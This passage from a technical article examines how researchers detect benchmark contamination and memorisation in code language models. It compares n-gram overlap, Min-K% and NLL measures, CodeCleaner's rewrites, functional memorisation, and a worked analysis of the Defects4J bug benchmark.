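| Type 3 | Also some statements | `s = sum(range(k + 1)); print(s); return s` |
| Type 4 | Everything except the behaviour | `return n * (n + 1) // 2` |

The first three clone types depend on the code's text, while Type 4 depends only on what the code does. A Type 2 clone with a different number may therefore behave differently from the original.

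### CodeCleaner's 11 rewrites

Cao and colleagues built CodeCleaner for people who want to rewrite a contaminated benchmark instead of collecting a new one. It has 11 automatic rewrites for Python. The team tried nine of these rewrites on 384 methods from The Stack, and all 11 on 324 classes from the libraries scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy. The classes averaged 164 lines, about eight times as long as the methods.

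They measured 50-character overlap with The Stack, and Min-20% under four models: CodeLlama, WizardCoder and two chat or instruction versions of StarCoder. The last two columns show how far each rewrite lowered the Min-20% score, averaged over the four models. A positive number means the code became less familiar.

| Rewrite | What it does | Methods | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip conditions | Negates an `if` and swaps its branches | 0.060 | 0.040 |
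| Change loops | Turns `for` into `while`, or the reverse | 0.073 | 0.001 |
| Change iteration | Loops over positions instead of items, or the reverse | −0.016 | −0.024 |
| Reorder conditions | Shuffles the parts of an `and` or `or` | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Shuffle methods | Changes the order of methods in a class | – | 0.062 |
| Add decorators | Puts lines such as `@timing` above a function | 0.502 | 0.282 |
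| Add parameters | Appends `*args` and `**kwargs` | 0.106 | −0.044 |
| Copy inherited methods | Pastes methods from a parent class into the class | – | −0.263 |
| Rename | Replaces names with synonyms | 0.348 | 0.281 |
| Normalise style | Makes quotation marks, spacing and brackets uniform | −0.049 | −0.029 |
| Switch naming style | Turns `new_data` into `newData`, or the reverse | 0.108 | 0.022 |

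With all the rewrites applied, mean overlap fell from 87% to 22% for the methods and from 66% to 32% for the classes. Overlap fell less in Java, where Cao and colleagues adapted four of the rewrites to 384 classes. Renaming, the most effective of the four, reduced overlap only from about 98% to 81%.

Much of the drop for Python came from normalising the style, which alone lowered the methods' median overlap from 92% to 63%. Cao and colleagues applied the other eight rewrites to code they had already normalised, so the medians for those rewrites, which go as low as 48%, include the effect of normalisation. On average, each of the eight lowered the overlap by only about 8 more points.

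Only decorators and renaming had much effect on how familiar the methods were to the models. Normalising the style, which reduced overlap the most, made the methods slightly more familiar to all four models. Measured from the normalised code, reordering conditions and changing the iteration each made the methods slightly less familiar to every model, by 0.02 to 0.04. With the effect of normalisation included, both rewrites made the methods slightly more familiar to three of the four models.

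Some of these rewrites can also break code. Python stops evaluating an `and` as soon as one part is false, so `x is not None and x.ready` is safe when `x` is `None`, but `x.ready and x is not None` crashes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rewrites may change what the code does. Anyone who uses such a tool on a benchmark should rerun the tests afterwards.

### Why overlap and Min-K% diverge

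This is probably because overlap depends on how the edits are spaced, while Min-K% depends on how unlikely they are under the model. This explanation is inferred from how the two scores work, and Cao and colleagues did not test it.

Changing one character breaks every n-gram that contains it, up to 50 of them when n is 50. If the corpus contains all of a 300-character snippet, not counting whitespace, then changing every 50th character of the snippet leaves no unchanged run of 50. The overlap falls from 100% to zero, although 98% of the characters are the same.

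Suppose the snippet has 100 tokens. The model gives 80 of them a log-probability of −0.05 and the other 20 a log-probability of −2, so the Min-20% score is −2. If the six edits only change quotation marks or similar details, the model may predict the tokens as well as before, in which case the score stays at −2.

Adding a line at the top has the opposite effect. Suppose the line has 25 characters and five tokens, each with a log-probability of −4. The snippet now has 105 tokens, so Min-20% covers 21 of them, the five new ones and 16 of the old:

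$$\frac{5\times(-4)+16\times(-2)}{21}=-2.48$$

| Version | Overlap | Min-20% | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | −2.00 | 1.55 |
| Every 50th character changed | 0% | −2.00 | 1.55 |
| One unlikely line added | 92% | −2.48 | 1.84 |

The added line shifts Min-20% by 0.48, about as much as decorators did in the experiment, even though the model predicts every original token exactly as well as before. The same line shifts the score less in a longer snippet, which may be why decorators affected the classes less.

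Overlap was even more sensitive to edits in Cao and colleagues' experiment because, with Marone and Van Durme's tiles, one changed character can remove 50 characters from the count, or a tenth of a 500-character copy. With an index of every n-gram, the count would lose only the changed character if at least 50 unchanged characters remained on each side.

Renaming lowers n-gram overlap by breaking matches and raises perplexity by adding unlikely tokens. Li, Wei and colleagues found that models give a variable's name a low probability where it first appears, whether or not the code was in the training data. Min-K% selects these low-probability tokens. CodeCleaner takes its synonyms from a thesaurus and turns `new_data` into `advanced_data`, a name that few programmers would choose. That name would probably raise perplexity even if the model had not been trained on the original function.

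### Rewriting unseen code as a control

Cao and colleagues rewrote only code that was probably in the training data, so their results can't show whether the rewrites disturbed memorised code in particular. The tester has to rewrite unseen code as well to find that out.

Li, Wei and colleagues did both. Their benchmark has 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half come from public training corpora, and half from popular GitHub repositories or commits that postdate the eight models they tested. They first rewrote only the members (the functions from the corpora) and left the non-members alone. These are the AUCs for Python with StarCoder2-7B:

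| Change to the members | Perplexity | Min-20% | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Reformatted | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| Renamed with synonyms | 0.548 | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| 10% of lines rewritten | 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.588 |
| 50% of lines rewritten | 0.483 | 0.474 | 0.603 |
| Renamed, and 20% of lines rewritten | 0.466 | 0.457 | 0.602 |

In the last row, perplexity is worse than guessing, because the rewritten members have higher perplexity than code the model has never seen. This result applies when the model trained on the original and the tester has an altered copy. It would not help a company that rewrote a file before training on it, since the model would then have trained on the rewritten version.

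When Li, Wei and colleagues rewrote both groups in the same way, reformatting and renaming hardly changed perplexity's AUC. Combining renaming with rewritten lines lowered the AUC of most methods only to about 0.55. Much of the drop in the table therefore occurs because rewriting makes any code harder to predict.

The reference model's score was more stable because rewriting tends to make code harder for both models to predict, and comparing the two cancels out much of that effect. But the score was a weak signal even before the rewriting, and for CodeLlama-13B it was no better than guessing.

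The difference that remains between members and non-members after both are rewritten may not come from memorisation either, because the non-members are newer. When Li, Wei and colleagues kept the same members but replaced the non-members with functions from 2026, perplexity's average AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.738. The models had not memorised the members any better, so the newer code must have been harder for them to predict.

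They also tried to undo the rewrites by having another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, put the code into a conventional style. For three models, this raised perplexity's average AUC on the most heavily rewritten members from 0.449 to 0.573. They interpret this as a sign that restyling recovered the memorised patterns. But they also restyled the non-members, which had not been rewritten before, so some of the gain may come from treating both groups alike.

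Some detection methods rewrite code to test for memorisation. The method in *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) edits the code in a prompt without changing what it does, then checks how the model's completions change. In Li, Wei and colleagues' Python tests, this method had an average AUC of 0.565, lower than the 0.612 for plain perplexity.

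### Whether rewriting removes contamination or hides it

All 384 methods in CodeCleaner's main experiment came from The Stack. When rewriting brought the overlap to 22%, the original methods were still in The Stack and the models had not changed. Rewriting made the methods harder to match to their originals, but it could not undo the models' exposure to those originals.

Rewriting the code could still make a benchmark fairer if models recall a solution only when the wording is familiar. Testing this would require checking whether models trained on the problems lose their advantage after the rewrite. Cao and colleagues measured only overlap and familiarity, so their claim that the toolkit resolves contamination goes beyond their evidence.

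In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) rewrote HumanEval until an n-gram search no longer matched it to the original, then fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B on the rewritten version. The model's score on the original benchmark rose from 36.0% to 81.1%. Training on a translation into C instead raised the score to 48.2%, and training on translations into five languages raised it to 67.1%.

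The gains from ordinary training would be smaller, because fine-tuning on a benchmark's answers affects a model far more than including them once among billions of training files. The experiment also altered the training copy and left the test unchanged, while CodeCleaner does the reverse. But it shows that a model can learn a solution in one wording and use it in another, so a score can be unreliable even when an n-gram search finds no overlap.

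### Functional memorisation

A model can also do the rewriting itself. Meeus and colleagues call it *functional memorisation* when a model reproduces the logic of a function from its training data but not the text. They require three conditions:

1. The model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. The two texts are not near-copies. Their BLEU score, which measures n-gram similarity from 0 to 1, is below 0.75.
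3. A reference model with the same prompt does not produce a version that meets the first condition.

The third condition uses the same comparison as counterfactual memorisation, but with an earlier checkpoint instead of a retrained model. The prompt contains the function's name, its parameters and up to 250 tokens of preceding code, but no description of what the function should do.

Running code from real repositories is difficult because most functions depend on other files, services or objects. Meeus and colleagues gave each function to a coding agent, Claude Code, which built the missing dependencies and ran the original and both models' versions on about ten inputs. The agent compared their results, errors, printed output and side effects, such as files written. The researchers accepted a test only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, and those inputs together executed 80%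 of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes.

The agents got usable results for about 90% of functions in most languages and 80% in Rust. For one set of Python functions, a fixed procedure using the same underlying model produced usable results for 12.8%, even with a second attempt at setting up the code.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model. The range was 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, with C and Rust the highest, 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. These percentages apply only to functions that Meeus and colleagues had used a language model to select because they contained specific logic that an owner might want to protect. Only 7% to 10% of the functions they sampled passed this selection.

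One of the functions calculates sales commission in three Bulgarian cities. Given only the function's first line, OLMo-3-32B wrote a table of commission rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv and applied the original's sales thresholds. It organised the code differently, so the BLEU score was only 0.26, but its results matched the original's on 80% of the inputs. Nobody could guess the rates from the function's name, and the reference model invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

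For OLMo-3-32B, text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. This is partly because the threshold is high. A version with a BLEU score of 0.70 counts as missed, although a person would notice the resemblance. The similarity measure also compares a model's output with one known source, so 92.2% is not the miss rate of a 50-character corpus search.

Comparing behaviour by running the code also misses some copying. Of the functions that text similarity flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original. In one case, the model copied code for a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word but replaced the secret key with a variable. The BLEU score was 0.88, but the behaviour matched on none of the inputs.

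The reference models are only approximate, which can bias the results in either direction. Some had already been trained on the code being tested. For instance, StarCoder's reference is StarCoderBase, whose training data included the same Python files. If such a reference reproduces a function, the test doesn't count that function as memorised, even if both models memorised it, so the measured rates are too low.

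The rates are too high if the later model is better at programming. Some of the published examples look like common exercises, such as one about a ticket clerk who has to give change. A more skilled model might recognise these from the function's name. Comparing the two models on functions that neither had seen would show how much of the gap is due to skill.

It is also hard to tell which function the model memorised. For Python, the functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour but not in text averaged 83 near-duplicates in meaning, but fewer than one in wording, in the data from that training stage. Functions it reproduced in neither way averaged 14 near-duplicates in meaning. The closest matches to the commission function all contained similar logic in different forms. The model may have learned the rates from the whole group, and removing textual duplicates would have left most of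 it in place.

### What a low overlap ratio can rule out

If a tester searches the complete training corpus with the 50-character index and finds no overlap, the corpus contains no unedited copy of any stretch of 99 or more characters from the snippet. This helps a developer check whether a file went into the training data unchanged.

A low n-gram overlap doesn't rule out a copy with different quotation marks or variable names, or the same logic in another form. Low overlap between a model's output and the original function also doesn't show that the model has forgotten the function, since the model may have implemented the same rules with different code.

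A looser search will find some of these copies. If the tester runs the snippet and the corpus through the same formatter, removes comments and replaces every name with a placeholder, the search will find Type 1 clones and most Type 2 clones. It will also find many more coincidental matches, as Gabel and Su did when they allowed for renaming, so a match that ignores names has to be much longer to count as evidence of copying.

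Detecting Type 4 clones requires comparing behaviour. Running every candidate is slow, at two to five minutes per function in Meeus and colleagues' tests, so they also asked language models to judge whether two functions were equivalent. The best judge found 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Only about 2% of the functions were equivalent, so at those rates roughly four in ten of its flags would be wrong. A judge like this can narrow the list of candidates, but the tester still needs to run the ones it flags.

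## A worked case: the Defects4J bug benchmark

Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, first released in 2014. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the developers' fix and a test that exposes the fault. Researchers use it mainly to evaluate automated program repair, in which software writes the fix. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the most widely used benchmark in that field. Many of the fixes have been public for over a decade, so models could easily have trained on them. Researchers have tested in several ways whether models memorised them, and the results disagree.

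### Repository membership, NLL and 5-gram accuracy

Ramos and colleagues tested nine open models on version 1.5 of Defects4J, which has 438 bugs. They scored the fixed version of each file because it contains the solution. For comparison, they used GitBug-Java, a benchmark of 199 bugs from January to October 2023 that was built to reduce the risk of contamination. They also used a random sample of 250 Java files from 2024 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars.

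They first looked up the repositories with "Am I in The Stack". Each of the three versions of The Stack they checked contained 80% of the Defects4J repositories. For GitBug-Java, the share was 61.1% in the first version and 38.9% in version 2.1. The 80% is a rough figure. It probably means four repositories out of five, because De Koning and colleagues report that the Defects4J data covered only five projects.

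*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) got a very different result by searching StarCoder's training data for near-copies of individual benchmark samples and checking the candidates by hand. It found 2 of 483 samples from Defects4J 2.0 (0.41%) and none from GitBug-Java.

Both results can be right. The 80% counts whole repositories rather than the files that were fixed, and many files had probably changed between the bug fixes and the time when BigCode copied the repositories. The 0.41% is a minimum because the search required two texts to share at least 70% of their combined token 2-grams. If the benchmark samples were single functions, the search would miss a 40-line function inside a 1,000-line file even if every line matched.

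Ramos and colleagues then measured negative log-likelihood (NLL) and 5-gram accuracy, which is how often a model predicts the next five tokens exactly. For NLL, they split long files into overlapping windows.

| Model | NLL: Defects4J | NLL: GitBug-Java | NLL: new Java | 5-gram: Defects4J | 5-gram: GitBug-Java | 5-gram: new Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
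| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 56% | 50% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 56% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

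CodeGen-Multi, a Salesforce model whose training data ends in 2022, stands out for its perplexity of 1.16 on Defects4J (an NLL of 0.15), compared with 2.34 on the new Java code. Given the start of one function from the Lang project, it wrote the next 12 lines exactly as they appear in the benchmark's solution. Those lines include the null check that fixes the bug and the comment "assume 3 matches", which would be hard to guess.

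Llama 3.1 70B's 5-gram accuracy on Defects4J is 51%, close to the nine models' average of 47% on the new Java code. Much of any Java file is predictable, so a score near 50% is no evidence of memorisation. The increase over a model's own accuracy on new code is more informative. CodeGen-Multi misses 52% of the 5-grams in new code and 18% of those in Defects4J, a reduction of about two thirds. Llama 3.1 70B's misses fall from 59% to 49%, a reduction of about one sixth.

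### How the comparison changes the verdict

The size of the NLL gap depends on which code represents the unseen group, and on whether the tester divides or subtracts.

| Comparison with Defects4J | CodeGen-Multi | Llama 3.1 70B | The seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Java NLL divided by Defects4J NLL | 5.67 | 1.94 | 1.31 to 2.37 |
| GitBug-Java NLL divided by Defects4J NLL | 3.87 | 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.47 |
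| New Java NLL minus Defects4J NLL | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| GitBug-Java NLL minus Defects4J NLL | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

These figures are calculated from the rounded values in the previous table, so they differ slightly from the published ratios of 5.63, 3.82 and 1.27. Ramos and colleagues cite the 1.27 ratio to argue that Defects4J is only slightly more predictable than GitBug-Java to Llama 3.1 70B. But the same model's ratio is almost 2 when Defects4J is compared with new Java code. Measured as a difference instead of a ratio, its gap to new code is 0.50, not far below CodeGen-Multi's 0.70.

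Neither comparison fully isolates memorisation. Ramos and colleagues warn that the new repositories may differ in kind from the benchmark's well-known projects, which could make the new code harder for any model to predict. They also noticed that some of the new files were adapted from older ones, which would make them easier to predict. GitBug-Java's fixes date from 2023, but much of the code around them may be older, and the team gives 2024 as the cutoff year for Llama 3.1. If Llama had memorised parts of both benchmarks, the ratio between them would be close to 1.

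Each ratio compares two scores from the same tokeniser, so the other models can serve as a control. If Defects4J were just easier to predict than GitBug-Java, all nine models should have similar ratios. Eight have ratios between 1.05 and 1.47, but CodeGen-Multi's is 3.87. Easier code can't plausibly explain that gap, so CodeGen-Multi has almost certainly memorised a good deal of the code in these files.

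It may still not have memorised most of the fixes. Ramos and colleagues point out that the buggy and fixed versions of a file usually differ by only a few lines, so a model that had trained only on the buggy version would also have a low NLL on the fixed one. Suppose a fixed file has 1,000 tokens, of which the fix changed 10. If the unchanged tokens have an average NLL of 0.12 and the changed ones an average of 3, the file's NLL is

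$$\frac{990\times 0.12+10\times 3}{1000}=0.149$$

The file as a whole would look memorised, although the model gives each token of the fix a probability of only about 5%.

A model can be familiar with a benchmark's code without having trained on the benchmark. CodeGen-Multi came out before SWE-bench, yet its NLL on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, is 0.38, compared with 0.73 on new Python code. The projects are older than the benchmark, and some of the fixes date from 2017.

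An average over hundreds of files also can't identify which ones a model has seen. Zhou and colleagues took 1,300 benchmark samples, half of which were known to have copies in StarCoder's training data, and ranked them by perplexity. Only 40% to 50% of the samples with the lowest perplexity had copies, no better than picking at random. The test was hard because the other half were lookalikes that the duplicate search had flagged by mistake.

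### Model size and training budget

Ramos and colleagues fitted a regression to see how a model's size and the amount of text it trained on affect its scores. Each extra billion parameters lowered the predicted NLL by 0.002 and raised the predicted 5-gram accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Each extra trillion training tokens lowered the predicted NLL by 0.014 and raised the predicted accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. They take the result for size as a sign that larger models memorise more.

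The regression can't show whether larger models memorise more, because it averages over all seven datasets, including the new repositories, and better models predict all code better. It would have to test whether model size lowers NLL more on Defects4J than on unseen code.

The published figures allow a simple version of that test within two model families:

| Change in NLL from the smaller to the larger model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java |
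|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

Both larger models improved most on Defects4J. Llama's improvement was only 0.03 more than on GitBug-Java, too little to support any conclusion. Gemma's was 0.10 more, and its 5-gram accuracy rose by 16 points on Defects4J, compared with 6 on GitBug-Java and 3 on new code. Gemma 2 27B has therefore probably memorised some of the Defects4J code, though far less than CodeGen-Multi has.

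Ramos and colleagues also conclude that Llama 3.1 memorised less than CodeGen-Multi because it trained on far more data. They give the difference as 30-fold in the text, but their table of models implies 15-fold. A larger corpus may well dilute the effect of each file, but the two models also differ in design and training data mix, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

### Sensitivity to renamed variables

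Djiré and colleagues came to a more reassuring conclusion with a method that needs no token probabilities. They tested eight code models on 19 benchmarks, altering each input a little more at each step. For program repair, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. They asked for three answers at each level and averaged the model's performance, then took the largest drop between one level and the next:

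$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_j\,(m_j-m_{j+1})$$

Here m is the average performance at level j. One of their formulas defines m as the distance from the correct answer, which would reverse the sign, but their algorithm uses performance.

A high sensitivity score is meant to indicate memorisation. Sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to fix this kind of bug rather than just memorised the solutions.

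But very different models can have the same score, as in these invented cases:

| What the model does | Performance at successive levels | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the fix only from the exact wording | 0.90, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Can repair the bug only when the names give hints | 0.90, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Understands the bug | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Has memorised the fix from many slightly different copies | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.05 |
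| Can hardly ever repair the bug | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 |

Djiré and colleagues themselves suggest the possibility in the fourth row, that heavy duplication may make a model less sensitive to small changes around a memorised text. They add that this may be happening with Defects4J, which is quite plausible because its projects are popular libraries with many versions and copies.

Results for the other repair benchmarks also cast doubt on the measure. Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder's training data contained copies of all 40 programs in QuixBugs, a set of short programs with one-line bugs, but only 0.3% of those in ConDefects. If sensitivity mainly reflected memorisation, it should be higher on QuixBugs. But most of the models had their highest sensitivity on ConDefects, which suggests that high scores often reflect difficulty instead.

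The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because Djiré and colleagues did not test CodeGen-Multi. Both papers tested CodeLlama and StarCoder2, but in different sizes. In the NLL experiment, both families were only slightly better at predicting Defects4J than GitBug-Java. The papers also used different tasks. A model gets much stronger cues when it continues a file from its original text than when it is asked to repair one function, so it could reproduce the file and still fail to produce the fix.

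### Repair rates on rewritten bugs

De Koning and colleagues also altered the buggy code, but kept it natural. They renamed variables with plausible synonyms and made changes such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops. They gave seven models the original and rewritten bugs, with ten prompts for each version, and measured how often each model produced a fix that passed the tests.

On Defects4J, all seven models did worse on the rewritten bugs. The drop ranged from 4.0 percentage points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models that had supposedly memorised little. On GitBug-Java, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about equally well on the original and rewritten bugs. Memorisation of Defects4J would produce this contrast.

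Part of each drop, however, arises because the researchers kept only bugs that the model had solved at least once in their original form. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of a group of bugs. With ten attempts at each, it will fail every time on about 35% of them. Excluding those leaves an average of about 15% on the rest. Ten more attempts on the unchanged code would average 10%, an apparent drop of five points. This effect could account for most of StarCoder2's fall from 14% to 6%, but not all of Llama's, because it can't exceed ten points when the model gets ten attempts.

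Llama 3.1 8B may simply perform poorly on rewritten code. Running it on rewritten GitBug-Java bugs would have helped check this, but the team tested only three commercial models on those. These models had solved just 37, 17 and 15 of the original bugs, so even the contrast between the benchmarks is uncertain.

De Koning and colleagues also found that, among the half of the bugs with the lowest NLL, a lower NLL was associated with a larger drop in success rate (rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.40 for the four open models). They see this as further evidence of contamination, but code with a low NLL may also be easier to repair, which leaves more room for the success rate to fall. For three of the four models, the drop grew again for the bugs with the highest NLL, which memorisation doesn't explain.

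Other researchers use rewritten bugs to defend their own results. *CausalRepair* (2026) reports that its repair system fixed 289 bugs in a rewritten Defects4J, compared with 97 for DeepSeek alone. The extra fixes are good evidence that the system adds something to the model. But memorisation may still have played a part, since DeepSeek may have trained on the original bugs.

### Comparing the fix with the bug

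For CodeGen-Multi, the evidence is strong enough to rule out Defects4J as a fair test. For newer models, it supports only the weaker conclusion that the code is unusually familiar to them and that some may have memorised some of the fixes. *ASAD* (2026), a paper on a debugging system, overstates the NLL and 5-gram results when it cites them as showing that Llama 3 and Mistral treat established benchmarks much like unseen code. It also argues that its best repair rate, 32.5%, is evidence against memorisation, because models relying on memorised solutions would have near-perfect rates. But a model that had memorised a fifth of the fixes could easily have a rate of 32.5%.

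A better test would score only the lines the fix changed. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, did this with 16,899 one-statement Java bugs from another dataset. They searched an index of The Stack v2 for the buggy and fixed versions of each statement, then compared the model's perplexity on the two, given the same preceding code. StarCoder2-7B had lower perplexity on the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix was in the corpus, 57% when neither version was, and 44% when only the bug was. Exposure therefore seems to affect which version has lower perplexity, although the groups may differ in other ways. For instance, the bugs in the last group had gone uncorrected for much longer.

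For Defects4J, a tester could compare how often the model prefers the fix with how often it does so for recent bugs from the same projects, using fixes of similar length made after the model's training data ends. Familiarity with a project and any general preference for correct code should affect both groups about equally. Suppose the model prefers the fix for 80% of the Defects4J bugs and 60% of the recent ones. With 400 bugs in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points, so a 20-point gap would be strong evidence that the model had memorised some of the fixes. If the model preferred the fix equally often in both groups, its low NLL on Defects4J would more likely come from familiarity with the surrounding code.
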